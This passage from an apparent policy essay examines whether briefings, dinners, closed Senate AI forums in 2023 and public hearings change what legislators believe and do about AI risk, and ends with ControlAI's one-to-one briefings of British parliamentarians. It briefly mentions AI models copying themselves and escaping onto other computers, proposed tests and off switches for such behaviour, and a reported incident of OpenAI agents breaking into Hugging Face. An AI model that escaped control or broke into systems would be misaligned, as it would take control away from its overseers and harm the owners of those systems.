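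There is decent evidence, mostly from 2015, that a caucus staffer can win some cosponsors for low-profile bills, but much weaker evidence that a lobbyist with the same facts can't. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Alan Yan that gives another reason to expect lobbyists to struggle. In it, a phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. They also point out that the lobbyists in their own study arrived when the text of the bills was almost final, so the results don't cover help with drafting.

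### Dinner, public opinion and a matched researcher

The place of a meeting may matter too. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) randomly varied whether lobbyists met legislators' staff socially or in a formal office to discuss an item in a state's education budget. According to Camp and colleagues, taking the staffer to dinner raised the legislator's public support by 12 points, whereas a conversation in the capitol building did not reliably change it.

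Twelve points is more than double what Zelizer achieved, and it lends some weight to Sarah West's suspicion that Sam Altman's private dinner with lawmakers in 2023 helped win him a friendly hearing. But a dinner differs from an office meeting in more than privacy. It lasts longer, the lobbyist may pay, and the guest may feel he owes something in return. If the lobbyists made the same case in both places, better information can't explain the advantage of dinner, so the result would worry a critic of private access more than it would please a defender. The experiment was also run by a lobbying firm, which has some interest in showing that dinners work, and one of the researchers, Pamela Lopez, is a partner in a lobbying firm, according to the team's own article, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* (Sadhwani, Lopez and colleagues).

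In Vietnam, Malesky, Todd and colleagues told legislators about public opinion instead of policy (*Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes*, 2019). They worked with the National Assembly's library before a 2018 debate on an education law. One random group of delegates received charts showing what citizens in their province thought about education. Another received the views of local businesses, and a third got neither. All three groups had the same background material on what the Communist Party wanted.

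Delegates who saw the citizens' views were 23 percentage points more likely than the third group to say they felt prepared for the debate, and 11 points more likely to speak about the law. The views of businesses made no significant difference. Delegates who had seen the citizens' views were more likely to speak when more delegates from their province had seen them too. But the views did not seem to reach colleagues who had not seen them, unlike the information in Zelizer's shared offices. The evidence on whether delegates used the information in their speeches was mixed.

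A one-party assembly differs greatly from the US Senate, and legislators who feel prepared may still be wrong. But this is one of the few experiments in which researchers asked legislators about their state of mind as well as counting what they did. The results also suggest that a briefing can change who speaks without changing anyone's view of the subject, which would affect the agenda.

Kalla and Broockman's experiment with donors took place in Congress but tested only who gets a meeting. The closest congressional test of what a meeting achieves is a trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that finds out what an office is already working on and introduces it to researchers in that field. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), written by people who designed the trial, reports that legislators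 randomly assigned to the programme introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence. Their offices also came to value scientific evidence 7% more as a way of understanding problems, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*.

This programme offered continuing contact, which a one-hour briefing can't. But it matched researchers to offices based on the offices' existing priorities. An office that had never thought about AI would have got no researcher on AI, so the trial can't show whether outsiders can make a new risk a priority for a legislator. A bill can also refer to research without following it.

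### Emails about AI

Only one of these experiments with legislators was about AI. In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who also worked on Jacobson's survey of state legislators, emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices on behalf of an AI think tank. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff) compares three kinds of message. Some offices received a story, such as one about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet, and the control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar in December.

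The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher with a story. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that stories did at least as well, because they had expected expert information to do better on such a technical subject. Legislators of both parties responded equally to messages about ethics and about economics. Interest was higher in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

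These percentages are relative, and Schiff and Schiff's summaries do not give the control group's engagement rate. If 2 in every 100 control offices engaged, a 28% increase would add about half an office per 100, a tiny effect on how many legislators pay attention. If 20 did, it would add between five and six, which would be useful to any group that emails legislators.

Clicks also don't measure belief, since someone may open a story about a wrongful arrest out of curiosity, and the person who clicks may be an aide. The experiment is still relevant to the agenda, because it suggests that in 2021 the ethics of AI could get as much notice as competition with China. It can't show how legislators would have reacted to a warning about extinction, because neither framing was about that. A story that attracts attention also doesn't always win support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in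 *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

### Extinction risk before a Harvard audience

A search of preprints found no randomised test of whether briefings change legislators' beliefs about AI risk, though one may exist elsewhere. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned readings about AI safety, including pieces by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, but its participants were AI experts. The closest study of a live event had a Harvard audience and no control group.

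On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put counterarguments to him, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

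The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median shifted by a whole bracket because a few people in the middle of the group moved into the higher one. Most people (54) gave the same answer before and after, while 29 gave a higher answer afterwards and 6 gave a lower one.

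Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Many senators were newcomers in 2023. If they react like the Harvard newcomers, a first briefing would change their beliefs more than any later one. But people were asked how much they had known only after the event, and someone whom Soares had just shaken might have understated their prior knowledge.

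The study has more serious problems. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are already interested, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Those who answered the second survey had just heard an hour of argument and may have given the answer they thought was expected, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, whose organisation campaigns on this issue. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the pressure to agree.

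Still, unlike the experiments on bills, the study surveyed the same people about their beliefs before and after. Its results make it plausible that an hour-long event can change what some listeners say they believe about extinction, at least for the evening. They don't show whether a legislator would then act, since none of the 89 participants had to think about a party leader or a primary opponent. The campaign group ControlAI, which briefs British parliamentarians one at a time, has better evidence on action because it counts how many later sign its statement, but it too lacks a comparison group.

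### How many legislators a test would need

Nobody needs the speaker's permission to flip a coin over which senators to invite. The harder problem is that there are so few senators. Suppose 10% of legislators would cosponsor an AI bill anyway, and a briefing raises this to 15%, an effect as large as Zelizer's. The usual formula for the number of legislators needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

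Here p₁ is the share of legislators who would cosponsor without a briefing, and p₂ is the share who would with one. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called 80% power. If p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 legislators in each group. The two groups together would be about two and a half times the size of Congress.

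With 100 senators split in half, the experiment could reliably detect a rise in cosponsorship only if it were about 22 points or more, from 10% to 32%. That would mean 5 of the 50 senators without a briefing cosponsoring the bill, and 16 of the 50 with one. Very few briefings can be that persuasive. If a real Senate experiment found no significant effect, we would learn almost nothing about whether briefings have effects of the size that Zelizer found. An experiment with all 435 House members could detect a smaller rise, but it would still have to be about 9 points or more.

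Zelizer got around this by using many bills. If he had briefed half of his 76 legislators on a single bill, the standard error would have been about 7 points, too large to detect an effect of 5. With 16 bills, he had 1,216 decisions to compare, which reduced the standard error to 2.2. He could also compare each legislator's decisions with and without a briefing, so a member's habit of signing nearly everything no longer distorted the result. Adjusting for such habits and for each bill's popularity reduced the standard error further, to 1.7.

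The same design would help in the Senate. If each senator were briefed on a random five of ten AI bills, there would be 500 decisions with a briefing and 500 without, enough to detect a rise of about 6 percentage points. But the design works only if a briefing on one bill doesn't change a senator's view of the others. That assumption is reasonable for a scholarship rule and a tax break. It is much less reasonable for AI bills, because a senator who comes to fear losing control of AI after hearing Geoffrey Hinton will see every AI bill differently, including the five she wasn't briefed on.

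Senators also talk to one another. Suppose a briefing raises support from 10% to 15% among those who attend, and their colleagues pick up 60% of that effect, as office-mates did in Zelizer's study. Support among the colleagues would then be 13%, and the experiment would need about 4,700 legislators in each group to detect the 2-point difference.

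## The 2023 Senate forums and the public hearings: which risks went forward

The Senate's 2023 sessions on AI allow a rough comparison of private and public expert advice, though the Senate has never run an experiment on this. Senate leaders taught senators about AI in private briefings and forums while a Judiciary subcommittee questioned some of the same experts in public. Each series led to a written plan, and both plans are public, along with the speakers' names and many of their written statements. Readers can compare the risks senators heard about with the ones they then proposed to act on, but can't tell what any senator privately believed.

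### Three briefings and nine forums

The private series opened with three briefings for all senators in the summer of 2023. One of them, on 11 July, was the first classified all-senator briefing devoted entirely to AI. Schumer then hosted nine forums between 13 September and 6 December with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. The four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 experts at the forums.

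Schumer argued that the usual committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast, Miller reported. According to MeriTalk, the forums were to run alongside hearings so that Congress could produce policy in months instead of years. The hosts also hoped that people from different parts of the AI world, who seldom met, would challenge one another candidly.

The first forum left little time for that. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described a plan for two three-hour sessions of guided questions, with all 22 invited speakers in the morning and deputies replacing some executives after lunch. Fortune (2023) reported that each speaker got three minutes on a topic of their choice. At that length, the opening statements alone would have taken more than an hour.

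NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* quoted complaints from both parties. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, called the event "flashy and high-profile" and said senators had "no opportunity to be heard". Warren said tech billionaires wanted rules that would keep them dominant and should not get to ask for those rules in a closed forum. Letting senators speak would have addressed much of Thune's objection but little of Warren's.

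The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* was milder. It found some value in lawmakers sitting and listening for once, but called for dialogue at later forums because prepared remarks from chief executives do little to help lawmakers ask basic questions.

Later forums were smaller and more conversational. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Miller that senators took great interest in who should be liable when an AI product causes harm. But few senators were coming by then, compared with more than 65 at the first forum. Besides the hosts, Miller names 11 who came to at least part of the two forums on 8 November and five who came on 29 November. Apart from the two Republican hosts, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana is the only Republican Miller names from 8 November on, so any lessons from the later forums reached mostly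 Democrats and staff.

### Who spoke

The hosts' published lists contain 174 names, including the deputies at the first forum. Five people appear twice. The table sorts the names by main affiliation.

| Forum | Companies and trade groups | Unions | Advocacy and professional groups | Think tanks and research nonprofits | Universities | Officials and others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
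| 1. Opening forum | 19 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| 2. Innovation | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 11 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 8. Catastrophic risk | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
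| 9. National security | 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| All forums | 77 | 16 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 174 |

Some people could be counted in more than one column. Eric Schmidt is counted under the think tank he chaired, although he used to run Google, and Michèle Flournoy under another think tank, although she also ran a consulting firm.

Companies and their trade groups supplied 44% of the names overall and 61% at the first forum, which had by far the largest audience of senators. The other forums were more mixed than critics of the first had feared. Unions outnumbered companies at the workforce forum, and advocacy groups had twice as many seats as companies at the privacy forum. The national security forum was probably the least balanced. In Miller's view, only two civil society groups (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one engineers' union offset the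 technology and defence industries there.

A seat at a forum did not guarantee much speaking time. The fourth forum had 16 speakers and lasted two hours. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of that time. He described how Ukraine used his software to identify Russian soldiers. A union leader replied that employers and governments also use facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters. The hosts had wanted this kind of exchange. But Dominique Harrison, a researcher on racial equity, wanted to say more about discrimination in lending and didn't get another turn.

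The chair, as well as the guest list, influenced which risks came up. Schumer's opening remarks at the national security forum ran to about 450 words and mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. He put the first questions to Schmidt. Most of the industry speakers then asked for more government money to develop AI faster, and the group spent little time on the dangers of spending it. Matthew Biggs, the engineers' union president, objected to "throwing billions of dollars out the window" on unproven technology.

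### The forum on doomsday

The eighth session, on the morning of 6 December, was devoted to catastrophic risk. The speakers who took the risk of extinction most seriously included Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a senior scientist. The other speakers included Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor well known for doubting warnings about extinction, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology.

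Schumer began by giving each of the 17 speakers thirty seconds to state the chances that artificial general intelligence (AGI) ends in disaster, or "p(doom)", and that it goes well, or "p(hope)". AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Bourgon gave a double-digit figure but told Miller that a precise number wasn't very useful, because every plausible one was unacceptably high. Russell refused to answer, arguing that people will decide the outcome, so it isn't something to forecast like the weather.

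Russell also told Miller that some speakers had put the chance of doom at zero. He said these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest, and he was a little surprised that the hosts had invited them. Russell was on one side of the argument himself, as a leading signatory of a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Financial interest also doesn't predict opinions that reliably, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly warned about extinction. Still, his account is a rare report of what experts said they believed when a senator asked them directly in private, though nobody seems to have asked the senators the same question.

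The sharpest disagreement was over whether AGI should be the main worry. Okezue Bell, who led the youth technology group Fidutam, said many speakers thought that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters later. Some also raised the possibility that AI companies were stoking alarm to get rules that would keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed this idea. The group may have had good reasons, but the public could not hear them, and outside critics kept making the charge.

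Musk and Schmidt had also raised extinction at the first forum, according to an attendee who spoke to Fortune, but the hosts did not mention it in their accounts afterwards. Schumer told reporters about health care, jobs, immigration, regulators and elections, and said deceptive AI content was the most urgent problem because of the 2024 vote (FedScoop, *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*). The official summary of the forum lists the workforce, national security, elections and health care.

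### What the hosts asked for

The four hosts published a policy roadmap in May 2024, which has no legal force. Most of it consists of requests to Senate committees, and the wording of each request shows how much the hosts were willing to endorse. Some requests "support" a law or a sum of money, while others encourage a committee to "explore" whether one is needed. The table shows how the roadmap handles each of the five groups of risks. Its last column lists proposals that speakers made at the forums or in written statements but the hosts did not adopt.

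| Risk | What the hosts backed | What they wanted committees to study | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | A comprehensive federal privacy law; legislation on AI-made child sexual abuse images; consideration of bills on other fake sexual images | Whether to require explainable systems; whether liability law needs new standards; AI in housing | A ban on opaque models where a simple one works equally well; any position on whether websites' legal immunity covers chatbots |
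| Jobs | Laws on training and retraining; consulting unions and other groups as companies develop and use AI | How to respond if AI displaces workers on a large scale | Workers' right to bargain over AI; limits on workplace surveillance |
| Misuse | Money to assess and counter AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear threats | Whether companies and government need a centre for sharing information on AI risks | Nothing obvious |
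| Rivalry with China | At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation; more AI for the military | When to restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when to classify them | Binding civil liberties safeguards for military and intelligence AI |
| Loss of control and extinction | Testing by companies, which should not release systems that fail industry standards; research on dangerous capabilities | When to require tests before release; how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be | A licensing agency |

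The spending target, the roadmap's most definite request, came from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, and not from the forums. Schmidt had chaired that commission, and Ylli Bajraktari, who also appears twice in the forum lists, had been its executive director. By the hosts' account, everyone at the innovation forum agreed that the government should spend at least as much as the commission had recommended. The guests at that forum included investors, AI companies and university researchers, many of whom could expect to benefit. This is fairly good evidence that access matters, though Schumer could have read the figure in the commission's public report.

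The hosts said they had looked for "areas of consensus", which worked against any risk that divided the speakers. According to their summary of the eighth forum, speakers "varied substantially" in how much catastrophic risk worried them, but agreed that more research was necessary. The roadmap then asked for research. The hosts wrote of "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction, but none of their recommendations mentions extinction or loss of control. They put AGI under national security, directly after a passage about monitoring what America's adversaries are building. They asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and then work out a policy.

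Present harms got more support in writing, where the hosts endorsed a privacy law outright. They were much more careful about discrimination, acknowledging that "some have concerns" about it and encouraging committees to explore how AI affects different groups. But several speakers at the fourth forum had said these effects were already happening. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told the hosts that some AI products, such as software that screens job candidates by analysing video, don't appear to work for anyone. He suggested minimum performance requirements for the most consequential decisions. The hosts asked for testing of systems the government buys, and otherwise for case-by-case rules where necessary.

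Schumer had called election deepfakes the most urgent problem, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who attended the elections forum, already had bipartisan bills on AI in political advertising. Yet the hosts did not endorse those bills and instead encouraged companies to label AI-generated election content and put protections in place before the election.

### The critics' version, and what became law

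A coalition that included the AI Now Institute responded with what it called a shadow report. The coalition objected that after months of private meetings dominated by industry, the hosts had offered companies public money while proposing few enforceable rules. It wanted Congress to address discrimination, workers' rights, personal data, the environmental harm from AI and the market power of the largest companies.

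The coalition said little about extinction, so its complaint does not fit well with the charge that safety groups had used their access to crowd out present harms. Research funding and the military benefited most clearly. People worried about extinction had their own forum and got a request for a definition of AGI, while those worried about discrimination got a request for further exploration after having seats at several forums.

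Congress adopted little of the roadmap quickly. The Senate Rules Committee approved Klobuchar's election bills on the day the roadmap came out, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing them. It also did not pass the emergency AI spending or a comprehensive privacy law. The military recommendations were easier to enact because Congress passes a defence policy bill almost every year and members can add AI provisions to it.

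The clearest success was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The forums' hosts had supported considering such legislation. But Ted Cruz, who wrote the bill with Klobuchar, credited a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, and whose family spent months trying to get them taken down. A sympathetic victim and a narrow remedy probably did more for this law than anything speakers told senators in 2023.

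### The same warnings in public

The public hearings began on 16 May 2023, before any of the private briefings. Richard Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. Their first witnesses were OpenAI's Sam Altman, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University.

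Altman asked for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models. He also wanted outside audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. The head of the leading AI company was thus plainly describing loss of control on television. Montgomery wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI, a position her chief executive also argued for at the closed forum four months later.

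Senator Blumenthal also misunderstood a witness at the hearing. He read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term fear. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus later pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't said what was. The same correction could have happened in a closed session, but outsiders would not have seen the mistake or Altman's reluctance to clear it up.

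The evening before, Altman had dined at the Capitol with about 60 members of the House and demonstrated ChatGPT. Sarah West of the AI Now Institute thought the dinner had helped win him a friendly hearing. But the hearing was in the Senate, so the dinner can explain the senators' warmth only indirectly, for example through press coverage or talk between the chambers. Altman had also been meeting legislators individually, which fits West's broader point. Mike Johnson, now the Speaker, was one of the dinner's two hosts. In September 2026 he was reluctant to regulate AI, which suggests that the dinner did not persuade him to champion licensing.

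In July 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley heard from Bengio, Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out a large biological attack. Russell proposed a compulsory off switch that would be triggered if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He made this proposal publicly three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

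The third hearing was on 12 September, the day before the first closed forum. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also testified, and he attended the closed forum the next day, as did Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework for legislation a few days earlier. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It would also have let people sue companies over harm from AI. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems, and companies could not deploy them without taking part. The bill names loss of control as one of the dangers. In September 2026 the senators were still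 pressing leaders to take it up.

Within four months, Blumenthal went from reading an extinction warning as a remark about jobs to proposing licences for the most advanced models. This is one of the more visible changes of position in the record. It followed public hearings, but his staff, the news or unreported private meetings could also have prompted it. His framework covered much besides catastrophe, and he may have wanted a licensing agency for those other reasons.

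A third proposal fits neither series well. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators published a framework for extreme risks. It warned that advanced AI could help develop "biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons", according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). None of the four senators is on Miller's list for the forum on catastrophic risk. They may have sent staff, but they did not need to attend that session themselves to take up the subject.

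### Whom Congress invites to testify

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the whole series, lists nine witnesses at the first three hearings, of whom five were company executives and four were academics. No union or advocacy group testified. These public hearings had a higher share of company witnesses than the private forums did, and a much narrower range of witnesses overall. Academics made up 44% of the hearing witnesses, compared with 11% of the names on the forum lists.

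Nine witnesses are too few to support a general rule. The subcommittee later broadened its subjects to journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of AI company insiders, and other Senate committees also held AI hearings in 2023. But the strong showing of academics matches a pattern that Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* found in congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. Dye measured how new an issue was by comparing each hearing's summary in the Policy Agendas Project, an academic database, with the summaries of earlier hearings on the same topic. Academics appeared at only 21% of hearings, and made up 18% of the witnesses when they did appear. In the fullest model, their share was about six percentage points higher for a fairly new subject than for a fairly familiar one. Think tanks and federal agencies showed the opposite pattern.

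Dye attributes this to incentives: universities reward research on problems that politicians haven't noticed yet, while think tanks and agencies need to show that somebody uses their work. Russell and Bengio fit this explanation reasonably well, because academics were studying how to control advanced AI before most of Congress had heard of the problem. If Dye is right, researchers have their best chance of being heard in the first years of an issue, before experts with shorter, more convenient papers replace them. But the study only tracks who testified, so it can't show whether members listened.

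Committees also have political reasons for choosing witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. According to Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, the study found that partisan incentives affect whom committees invite. In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that close competition for power gives party leaders and interest groups chances to control what legislators hear. The witness list for a public hearing can therefore be as selective as the guest list for any closed forum, but outsiders can study the selection, as Ban and colleagues did.

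### Published reports that left out loss of control

State governments offer another check, because many set up advisory bodies on AI and published the results. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found 31 states with such committees and analysed the 18 reports that existed. They scored how fully each report covered benefits and risks, separately, in nine areas such as health and education. A score of 0 meant the report left them out, 1 that it mentioned them in passing, and 2 that it discussed them in substance.

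Across all areas, the 18 reports covered risks in less depth than benefits, and the gap was far too large to be chance. Out of a possible 36 points, benefits scored 30 and risks 21 for government services, while benefits scored 23 and risks 17 for health. No report named any risk from AI in agriculture.

The researchers then compared the risks in the reports with those in 65 academic and other documents that catalogue AI risks. Half of the 18 reports mentioned that AI can work worse for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17% of the documents. No report mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although 48% of the documents did. At most three reports (17%) mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the documents.

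The comparison is a little unfair to the states, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, because the documents were specifically about risk, while the committees also had other goals. Eleven of the 18 wanted to promote economic growth, and ten wanted to improve government services. A state committee also has more say over how its own agencies use chatbots than over how OpenAI trains a model. And all the reports appeared by 2025, before the incidents that made loss of control a common subject in Washington.

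Industry still had a large role in these bodies. New Jersey's committee said that AI policy should include underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside contributors came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Industry's share was higher than at the Senate forums. Publishing a report did not ensure a broad range of speakers, nor did it bring into the discussion the risk that Schumer had spent a whole morning on behind closed doors.

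### Two sets of senators with different aims

Comparing the roadmap with the Blumenthal and Hawley framework can't isolate the effect of meeting in private, because too much else differed. Schumer led the Senate and wanted a document that two Republican co-hosts would sign and many committees could use. Blumenthal and Hawley ran one subcommittee, already distrusted large technology companies, and needed only to agree with each other. Even if Schumer had held his forums in public, he would have had reasons to leave out licensing, which divided his guests. Evan Smith of the software company Altana, a guest at the second forum, told VentureBeat he was "heartened" to hear firm objections to licensing there.

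Catastrophic risk was on the Senate's agenda before the forums began. Schumer's list of planned topics in June 2023, three months before the first forum and a month after Altman's testimony, included "guarding against doomsday scenarios." Altman, Smith of Microsoft, Bengio, Russell and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, all spoke at both a forum and one of the subcommittee's hearings, so the two series may have influenced each other.

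That overlap does show, more narrowly, that the guest list can't explain why Schumer and his co-hosts left Bengio and Russell's warnings out of their firm recommendations. The two men gave those warnings to Blumenthal and Hawley in public and to Schumer's group in private, less than five months apart. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI, while Schumer's group asked committees to define AGI. Schumer's group had invited the warnings and spent a whole session on them, but left them out when the four senators decided what they could all sign.

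## The United Kingdom: one-to-one briefings on extinction risk

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meets British legislators one at a time and asks each to sign a statement it has already written. The legislators don't have to negotiate a text with one another, as Schumer's group did. The campaign is unusually well documented for a series of private meetings, although most of the documentation comes from ControlAI and people close to it.

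### From a cold email to a request

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is a first-hand account by García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many were members of the House of Lords (peers), and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

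At first she looked for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. That was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction, and more accepted than she expected. She followed up persistently and asked each person she met to suggest a colleague. A typical briefing lasted 45 minutes.

She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom were busy with constituents' problems, and some peers had none. Parliamentarians and their staff welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", as defenders of private briefings would predict. Several said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

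Parliamentarians and their staff also had doubts. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Some suspected that chief executives talked about catastrophe to attract investment, and others asked how a country that couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet could control something as powerful as advanced AI. García Martínez had an answer for each. For example, she answered the suspicion about investment by saying that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. Her replies are reasonable, but nobody with an opposing view was there to respond to them.

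She opens by showing the parliamentarian the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Sanders has also cited and letting them read the list of signatories, because she thinks a campaigner lacks the authority to claim convincingly that AI could cause extinction. She then explains what worries the signatories. She also uses short lines that a legislator can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built", and a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work.

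Relying on experts is sensible for a legislator with 45 minutes and no technical training. But a list of worried experts leaves out those who aren't worried, so a legislator can't learn from it how divided the field is. Such a meeting may change a legislator's view of who is worried about AI more than their understanding of why.

### What a signature shows

At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks the parliamentarian to support its three-paragraph campaign statement. The first paragraph reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and public services, then warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful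 AI systems".

García Martínez treats a signature as an acknowledgement of the concern that AI could cause extinction. Read literally, the statement commits a signatory to less. Its first paragraph reports what experts have said, so it is true even if extinction is very unlikely. The only claim about danger that signatories make themselves concerns security. The third paragraph doesn't mention a ban, and it refers to a promise in the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto. A Labour MP could therefore sign to hold the party to its word, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government.

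Still, people had warned ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support wording this strong. If they were right that the word "extinction" is embarrassing, signing is politically risky, so a signature is some evidence of real concern. García Martínez also values signatures because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she looks for actions instead. But some may sign partly out of politeness when the person asking is sitting across the table.

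Signatories' later actions are more informative. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for a defence think tank that all governments should be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, which goes well beyond the statement. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign publicly, has more mixed priorities. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) asked her what success would look like. She named both serious investment in British AI and recognition of superintelligence as a threat. She also complained that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models. In a Lords speech, Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, called for shared definitions and global coordination but not for a ban. Although all three support the same campaign, they would probably write quite different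 laws.

### Half of which parliamentarians?

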